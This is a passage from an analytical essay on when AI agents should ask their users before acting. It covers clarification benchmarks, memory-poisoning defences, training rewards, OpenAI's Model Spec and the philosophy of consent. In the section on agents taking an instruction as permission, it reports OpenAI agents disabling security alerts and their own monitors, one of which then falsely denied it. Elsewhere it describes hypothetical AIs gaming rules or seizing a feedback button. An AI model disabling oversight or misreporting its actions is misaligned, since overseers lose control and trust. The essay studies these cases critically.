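With κ at 0.1 and ε at 0.08, the agent should ask whenever p is between 18% and 82%. Suppose it meets three kinds of claim equally often, with p at 5%, 40% and 50%. If it never asks, its average loss is about 0.32. If it asks only about the second and third kinds, the loss falls to about 0.14. If it always asks, the loss is 0.18, which is still lower than if it never asks.

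Hossain and colleagues describe this as enlarging what the agent can achieve, and another of their theorems shows why. Many systems judge a claim by how long ago the old preference was last confirmed and which channel the new claim came through, and an attacker can imitate both. For any rule that uses only those two facts, the share of planted claims accepted plus the share of genuine claims rejected can't fall below a certain minimum. The researchers estimated this minimum at 66% in one test. A rule that trusted only claims from the user's own channel accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones, for a total of 66.4%. Asking the user can bring the total below the minimum because the answer adds new information.

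The formula is the value-of-information rule from the cat example, with the two possible losses set equal and an allowance for wrong answers. It therefore doesn't account for differences in stakes. If accepting a planted claim were 100 times as bad as rejecting a genuine one, by the same reasoning the agent should ask even when p was only 1%.

The theorem also assumes that answers are equally reliable in every situation and that the attacker can't tamper with them. Hossain and colleagues point out that this is nearly circular, because they define a genuine change of preference partly as one the user confirms, which makes the user's answer accurate almost by definition. They don't offer the theorem as evidence that real people answer accurately, and refer readers to their measurements instead.

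For those, they built an assistant that can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, set the claim aside for now, or ask. It asks when its uncertainty about which of these is right passes a threshold, which they set so that it would ask in at most one in twelve interactions. On 480 test conversations with 96 synthetic users, it asked in 7.8% of interactions. Of its questions, 79% were needed (its precision), and it asked in 70% of the cases where it should have (its recall). At those rates, it would ask about 78 questions in 1,000 interactions, about 16 of them needless, and miss about 26 that were needed.

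When the system should have asked but didn't, it cautiously set the claim aside nearly half the time. The rest of the time, it acted as if it knew the answer.

Asking helped modestly. When Hossain and colleagues gave a simpler memory system the same allowance of questions, the share of planted claims that influenced its responses fell from 34.8% to 30.5%. An AI judge preferred its responses to those of a model with no memory in 67.6% of comparisons, up from 66.1%. For CAPTURE, the figures were 11.5% and 71.5%. The simpler system also chose its questions less well, with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.47, but most of CAPTURE's advantage came from how it judged and stored claims.

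No real person answered any of these questions. The synthetic users' answers were stored replies, which were accurate 92% of the time. The researchers also replayed the conversations of 40 real people, using labels those people had given earlier as the answers. Those labels didn't record whether the assistant should have asked, so nobody could score its questions.

### Why training may favour guessing

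Agents may guess because their training rewards guessing. *When and What to Ask* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually give a model a complete request and grade only its final answer, without considering whether a question would have helped. Suppose developers train a model with the same kind of grading, and the model meets a request it has a 30% chance of guessing right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average. Asking a question scores 0, because a question isn't an answer and nobody is there to reply. After enough training, the model should learn to guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Measuring how much of agents' guessing this incentive explains would require comparing models trained with and without credit for useful questions.

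The obvious remedy is to include someone who answers the model's questions. Suppose the model would be right 90% of the time after a reply, and the grader deducts 0.1 for asking. Asking then earns 0.8 on average, well above what guessing earns. If the request was clear and the model would have been right 90% of the time without asking, answering immediately earns 0.9 on average, so it has no reason to ask. Without the deduction, the model could ask about everything without lowering its score.

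*When and What to Ask* introduces AskBench, which turns ordinary question-and-answer sets into conversations where a model can ask questions before answering. A second model decides whether each message from the model being tested is a question or a final answer. It also plays the user, revealing only what the tested model explicitly asks for, and grades the final answer against the original request. One version leaves out information, and another has the user confidently assert something false. The same method produces training material, with detailed grading criteria used to reward the model for handling these cases well.

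Li and colleagues train the decision to ask and the choice of question with separate rewards. For the choice of question, they measure how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer:

reward = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises that probability from 10% to 80%, the model receives a reward of three bits for the question. If the question is vague and the reply raises it only to 12%, the reward is about a quarter of a bit. The other reward comes at the end of the conversation and depends on whether the request was ambiguous. A model trained this way beat the best competing method on three benchmarks of questions about tables, passages and general knowledge. It had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the competing method used a larger model.

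*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes an agent that can attempt a task before asking anything. If a tool fails because information is missing, the agent asks for that information. This avoids many needless questions, but it works only when the missing information causes a failure. For example, an agent could switch off a freezer with soup inside without getting an error that would prompt it to ask.

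For all of this training, someone must first decide which requests are ambiguous or what the correct result is. That is easy when researchers have deleted a detail themselves. But to train a robot to ask about the soup, they would need examples of side effects that people mind and side effects that they don't. Training an agent to ask good questions about values therefore partly means teaching it values, as the middle claim suggests.

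### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which of their actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask as appropriate. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in details themselves while keeping side effects under control.

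OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. The German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, a model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying if the bank details have changed. The Spec also says that a model shouldn't treat a single request from an earlier conversation as a lasting preference, and that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher authority.

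Some of the new text addresses how far an AI may rely on predicting what a person would say, a question Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about in 2016. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that instructs the model to consider how users might respond to information they have overlooked or to a chance to think longer. The model may raise such points, but it mustn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made." So it can use its knowledge of people to choose what to ask, but must leave the answer to them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex follows a looser rule, since it approves most actions without consulting the user.

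Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar in substance to the old one, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The example of the changed bank details seems to have this problem. Such a change is a familiar sign of fraud, so almost anyone would know to check. An agent learns little from it about which unfamiliar changes its user would want to hear about.

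He also regrets that users can now override the rule that models should control side effects and tell people about them. The rule used to be among those at the highest level. He consulted an AI model and reports its answer that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

OpenAI doesn't expect asking to replace knowledge. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge situations that their instructions don't cover. On this point, the company has adopted something like the middle claim. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), it also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It is trying new training methods to teach them the Spec's values.

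### Agents that took an instruction as permission

Earlier that month, two of OpenAI's own agents had shown how far behaviour can depart from guidance. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), both were doing routine coding jobs inside the company. The first, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. The second removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

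A careful employee with the same instructions would probably have asked whether they covered the alerts. OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, and the difference matters for the reply to the collapse argument. If they were overzealous, they treated the instruction as settling a question it didn't address, and better training in when to ask might help. If they tended to evade monitoring, they had a reason not to ask, because the answer would probably have been no, and more practice at spotting ambiguity wouldn't fix that. The false denial is a further problem, because people can't make up for an unasked question by checking afterwards if the agent misreports what it did.

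### Values that no benchmark deletes

Most of these benchmarks test whether an agent asks about a missing detail of the task, while the collapse argument is about things that were never part of the task. When the family asks its robot to keep the electricity bill down, the request has no gap like those Ambig-SWE and LHAW create, because the robot knows what to achieve and how. If it switches off the freezer, the bill falls, and a benchmark that checked the bill would give it full marks. Even if the researchers had removed the sentence about the soup from the instructions, a test that scored only the bill would class the gap as harmless, because the robot lowered the bill without that information.

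A model could therefore get a perfect score on most clarification benchmarks and still destroy things people care about without asking. Conversely, a model that often fails to ask which file format you want might be quite good at recognising that you wouldn't want your photographs deleted.

UnderspecBench comes closer to measuring whether systems ask when they should, because it counts actions that go too far as well as failures to do the job. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test of unstated constraints also comes closer, but an agent can pass it by exploring its environment without asking anyone.

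The simulated users in these tests are also unusually easy to ask. Researchers give them the missing detail in advance, and they share it with any agent that asks for it. They don't get tired of questions or change their answers when the wording changes. Anthropic's testers, who let most dangerous commands through, were less reliable even on a fairly simple question about permission.

A more direct test would give an agent a task whose most efficient plan damages something nobody has mentioned but most people would want to hear about. It would also include equally large changes that nobody minds, to count needless questions. The agent couldn't use the size of a change to decide whether to ask, so it would have to judge what the change means to people. The test's designer would still have to think of the things people mind, so a high score would show that the agent asks about the values the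 designer thought of, but not whether it asks about others.

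## If AI systems already know much about human values, what is asking for?

A language model could help the designer of such a test, because it has learned about more things people mind than any one person could list. Shah made a similar point about GPT-3 in 2021, and if he was right, any capable AI will know something about values before it starts asking. But an AI that knows people well can often predict their answers, so the reason to ask at all is less obvious.

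### Knowledge without good motives

Armstrong's reply to Shah was mainly about motives. He imagined a superintelligent AI that wished people harm but had to follow Shah's rule of describing the options, explaining the consequences and asking. The AI would use all its ingenuity to defeat the rule's purpose, and unless the designers had defined the rule perfectly, it would only slow the AI down. An AI that wished nobody harm but cared only about satisfying the rule would also be dangerous. Armstrong suggested that it might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who gave it feedback forever.

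He saw a similar weakness in Byrnes's plan to have an AI behave only in ways that people find normal. Such an AI might make an explanatory video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, but choose a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that viewer. A supervisor who checked the video would see nothing unusual.

Shah assumed a "well-motivated" assistant from the start, so the malevolent AI isn't a counterexample to his proposal. Learning more about human values also wouldn't make that AI safer, since it would presumably already know them very well, as a successful fraudster does.

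Armstrong had a better argument for the importance of knowledge, which was that good motives depend on knowing what people value. An assistant might sincerely want to help and still use the hypnotic colours, if it didn't know that people consider this an unfair way to persuade them. To ask well, it has to know which issues matter to people and which ways of asking bring out their real views. Armstrong concluded that being well-motivated requires a lot more of human values than people normally assume, but he didn't show that it requires nearly all of them. He suggested that an AI could start with less if some other method of teaching values made it well-motivated enough to ask honestly. The answers would then improve its knowledge and its later questions.

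### Barnett and Yudkowsky

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made part of the alignment problem look easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. His example was OpenAI's then-new GPT-4.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, and that making an AI *care* about them was a separate problem. But he thought MIRI had also expected trouble with a third task, *value identification*, which means producing a function people can consult to reliably tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understands values doesn't provide this, because it might lie or say nothing when asked. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, so Barnett thought it was well on the way to providing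 such a function.

Barnett set the standard at the judgment of an ordinary person. He defended this with Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, in which the wisher's own brain contains all the judgments missing from the wish. He also cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail so dramatically at such a task.

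Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict people easily, and that the hard part was getting it to want the right things. He repeated this in his May 2024 preface to the burning-building essay. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but wouldn't remove the obstacle to building it.

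In a later exchange, Barnett replied that a function people can consult would also make it easier to get an AI to want the right things. Designers would only have to make the AI care about that one function, which is much simpler to point to than everything people value. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows how to make an AI care about a particular target. He added that the function has to exist as something physical. If it is a person who presses a button, an AI that wants the button pressed might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, partly because checking a result tends to be easier than producing it.

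Other readers argued about how much GPT-4 added. One pointed out that an AI could already have phoned a stranger to ask what was good, and nobody thought that would solve alignment. Another answered that a stranger lacks context and is too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model could be part of the agent's own reasoning. A third warned that a better model of the world makes it easier to specify undesirable goals as well as human values. The outcome depends on which kind of goal training is more likely to produce.

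Barnett seems to be right that designers no longer have to write out a list of values, which was the hopeless task in the burning-building story. Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't give an AI good aims, and the collapse argument's third premise is about aims. But if an agent does aim at what its principal wants, Barnett's proposal raises the possibility that it could ask a language model instead of its principal. That would work only as well as the model could stand in for the principal.

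### Good at averages

Models are very good at predicting what people think on average. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In the study, 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 9, and GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating for each scenario. Its predictions were closer to the averages than any of the 555 people's own ratings were. Three models from later in 2025 did better than 96% to 99% of the people.

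The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who were giving their own ratings, not trying to predict an average. It also shows why an average can be a poor guide to one person. The model could beat everyone only because everyone's ratings differed from the average, so even a perfect prediction of the average would be somewhat wrong about each of them.

Some of the mistakes were odd. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72. It also predicted that people would disapprove of reading in church (2.73, against an actual 6.43). Strimling and colleagues found that different models tended to make the same mistakes, so an agent that checked its prediction with a second model might get the same wrong answer.

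A model can also reach the same moral verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the best models matched the majority's ethical judgments about 88% of the time, which is about how often the human judges agreed with one another. But the models and the people relied on different moral grounds. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found a similar difference when five models judged whistleblowers. The models' verdicts broadly resembled people's, but the models saw the whistleblowers as kinder and less hostile than people did. A model that reasons differently from people may do well on familiar cases but go wrong on a new case where its reasons and ours lead to different verdicts.

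More capable models won't necessarily fix this. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models' moral judgments with those of a representative sample of people and found that the differences grew as the models became more capable.

### Worse at individuals and cultures

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four models to answer survey questions as particular people, given facts such as their age, sex and education. They compared the models with simple statistical predictors, including a table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On questions about American social attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the statistical baseline. The baseline used real answers from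 the same surveys, which the models didn't have, but an agent that predicts its principal's answers from general knowledge won't have them either.

The models also stereotyped people. Among real Americans, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but the models answered as though it explained up to 67%. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

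Stereotyping may be one reason why simulated people don't cover the variety of real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of 100 answers. They measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated person and to the most similar other real person, then divided the 95th percentile of the first distance by that of the second. Using the 95th percentile makes the measure sensitive to people whom the simulation represents badly. A score of 1 would mean that the simulated people were as good as another sample of real ones. On a survey of Americans' values, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude method that drew each answer separately from the totals for the same group did better, at 1.16, although it ignored any connection between a person's answers. Again, the crude method had data from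 the people it was trying to match.

Values also change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models described countries' values well at a single point in time but were unreliable about how those values had changed. An agent that works for a family for 20 years could similarly misjudge how the family's values have changed.

### What asking people adds to a prediction

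One study comes close to measuring how much a model gains from asking. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, updated November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. Models then predicted the same people's answers to survey questions they hadn't seen.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy |
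|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to surveys | 69.3% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys together | 72.8% |
| *For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks apart* | *79.5%* |

People agreed with their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so a predictor couldn't be expected to do much better. Interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographic facts and this figure. Knowledge about other people also helped, since a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. But neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of what people would do in economic games with money at stake.

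Answers on one subject may not reveal much about another. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested it in 19 new studies, on matters such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The average correlation between the model's answers and the real person's was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model knew only 14 demographic facts. The 500 answers made no significant difference to how close the model's answers were to the person's on each scale. So an agent can't safely interview its principal once and predict everything from then on. When it needs to know the principal's view on a new subject, it should ask about that subject.

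An agent could know someone's values perfectly and still not know what is in that freezer. As models learn more about values, facts like this will probably make up a larger share of what they need to ask about.

Asking can also reveal that the principal is unusual. Nearly every patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive would want one, but a committed Christian Scientist might refuse. A model that predicted "yes" for everyone would almost always be right, but it would be wrong about exactly those patients who had the most reason to want to be asked. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, notes the same limitation for patients who have atypical preferences or are poorly represented in the training data.

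The agent may not know that it is making such a mistake. An agent that is certain of the answer expects to gain nothing from asking, so its designers would have to make it ask about some cases where it is confident. Suppose an agent believes its predictions are right 99% of the time, and it checks 50 of them, chosen at random, with its principal. If it is really right only 90% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least two answers will contradict its predictions. If its confidence is justified, that chance is only 9%. Fifty questions over a year is a modest burden. But random checks that reliably find common mistakes can easily miss a rare one, even if it is disastrous.

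### When the AI is right about the yes

Suppose none of this applies. A neighbour comes to the door and asks to borrow the family's ladder. The family is in the garden, a few steps away. The robot correctly predicts that they would say yes and hands over the ladder without asking them. The neighbour returns it undamaged. Has the robot done anything wrong?

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that a perfect prediction of the answer is as good as the answer. That seems true for preventing disasters, and asking about the ladder would have changed only who made the decision. But many philosophers think permission is more than information about what somebody wants. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out the view that consent is a power a person has to *use*. On this view, if you would have consented but nobody asked you, you haven't used that power, and your hypothetical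 consent is "no consent at all", just as an athlete who would have won a race doesn't get the medal.

Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. You shouldn't take the book, even though you correctly predict that the colleague would say yes.

Someone who thinks asking is mere ceremony can reasonably reply that the colleague cares about both the book and being asked, and that you predicted only one of these. A robot that knew people really well would also predict the resentment and would ask the principals who want to be asked, so permission seems to be one more value for it to learn. If the family in the garden truly wouldn't mind, it is hard to see what complaint they could have.

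Enoch discusses another argument for the same conclusion. A patient would consent to a transfusion because she wants to live and has people she loves. Those reasons already seem to justify the transfusion, so her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. Similarly, if the robot knows why the family would lend the ladder, it has all the reasons it needs. Enoch replies that this overlooks *whose* reasons they are. A doctor who withholds blood from a Christian Scientist needn't believe in Christian Science. The doctor's reason is that the patient believes in it, and respecting her autonomy means letting her own commitments govern what happens to her.

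That reply makes predictions important when nobody can answer. Enoch compares the Christian Scientist with a patient who would refuse the transfusion only because he is terrified of needles. If both are unconscious, the prediction is that both would refuse, but Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the second patient, who doesn't identify with his fear. An AI that predicted both refusals perfectly would still have to know the reasons for them.

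Enoch separates this concern from *sovereignty*, a person's authority to decide for themselves. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though salt is not central to who he is. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can help people live by their deep commitments but can't satisfy their claim to sovereignty, which requires an actual decision. By this standard, the robot did wrong the family slightly, because it made a decision that was theirs to make.

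Philosophers also disagree about whether a decision has to be communicated. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) describes a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father silently waives his right to the money, and Renzo thinks the son then hasn't violated his consent, although trying to take the money was still disrespectful. If consent can be silent, the father's words would serve only to inform his son, and a robot that could read his mind wouldn't need them. This is the strongest support for the view that asking is a formality, but it applies only to people who have made a decision, as the father has. The family in the garden hasn't thought about the ladder, so the robot has no decision to read yet.

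Medicine generally uses prediction only when patients can't answer for themselves. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that doctors should follow the wishes of adults who can decide, and that they ask what a patient *would* have chosen only when the patient has lost that ability. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model in 2014 to help with such cases. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* discusses a version that would learn from the patient's own data. Its supporters can say that choosing what the patient would have chosen is one way to respect their autonomy, while critics object that how the choice is made also matters. But a surgeon who relied on an excellent prediction and operated on an awake patient without asking would be in serious trouble, even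 if the patient had been about to agree.

Requiring permission also has a practical advantage, whoever is right about sovereignty. People can check whether an agent asked and what they answered, but they can't easily check whether it really predicted a yes. If OpenAI's agents had been free to act on predicted approval, the one that switched off security alerts could have said that it expected its user to agree, and nobody could have proved otherwise. A malevolent AI could make the same excuse for anything. Armstrong's objection still applies, since such an AI would also look for ways around a rule that made it ask, but the rule would be an added obstacle.

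The family can make the decision about ladders without being asked each time. They can tell the robot once that it may lend the neighbours anything except the car, which gives it real permission to lend the ladder, the drill and the folding chairs. If a neighbour then asks to borrow the spare house key, the instruction allows that too, but the robot needs to know the family well enough to realise that they would want to be asked.
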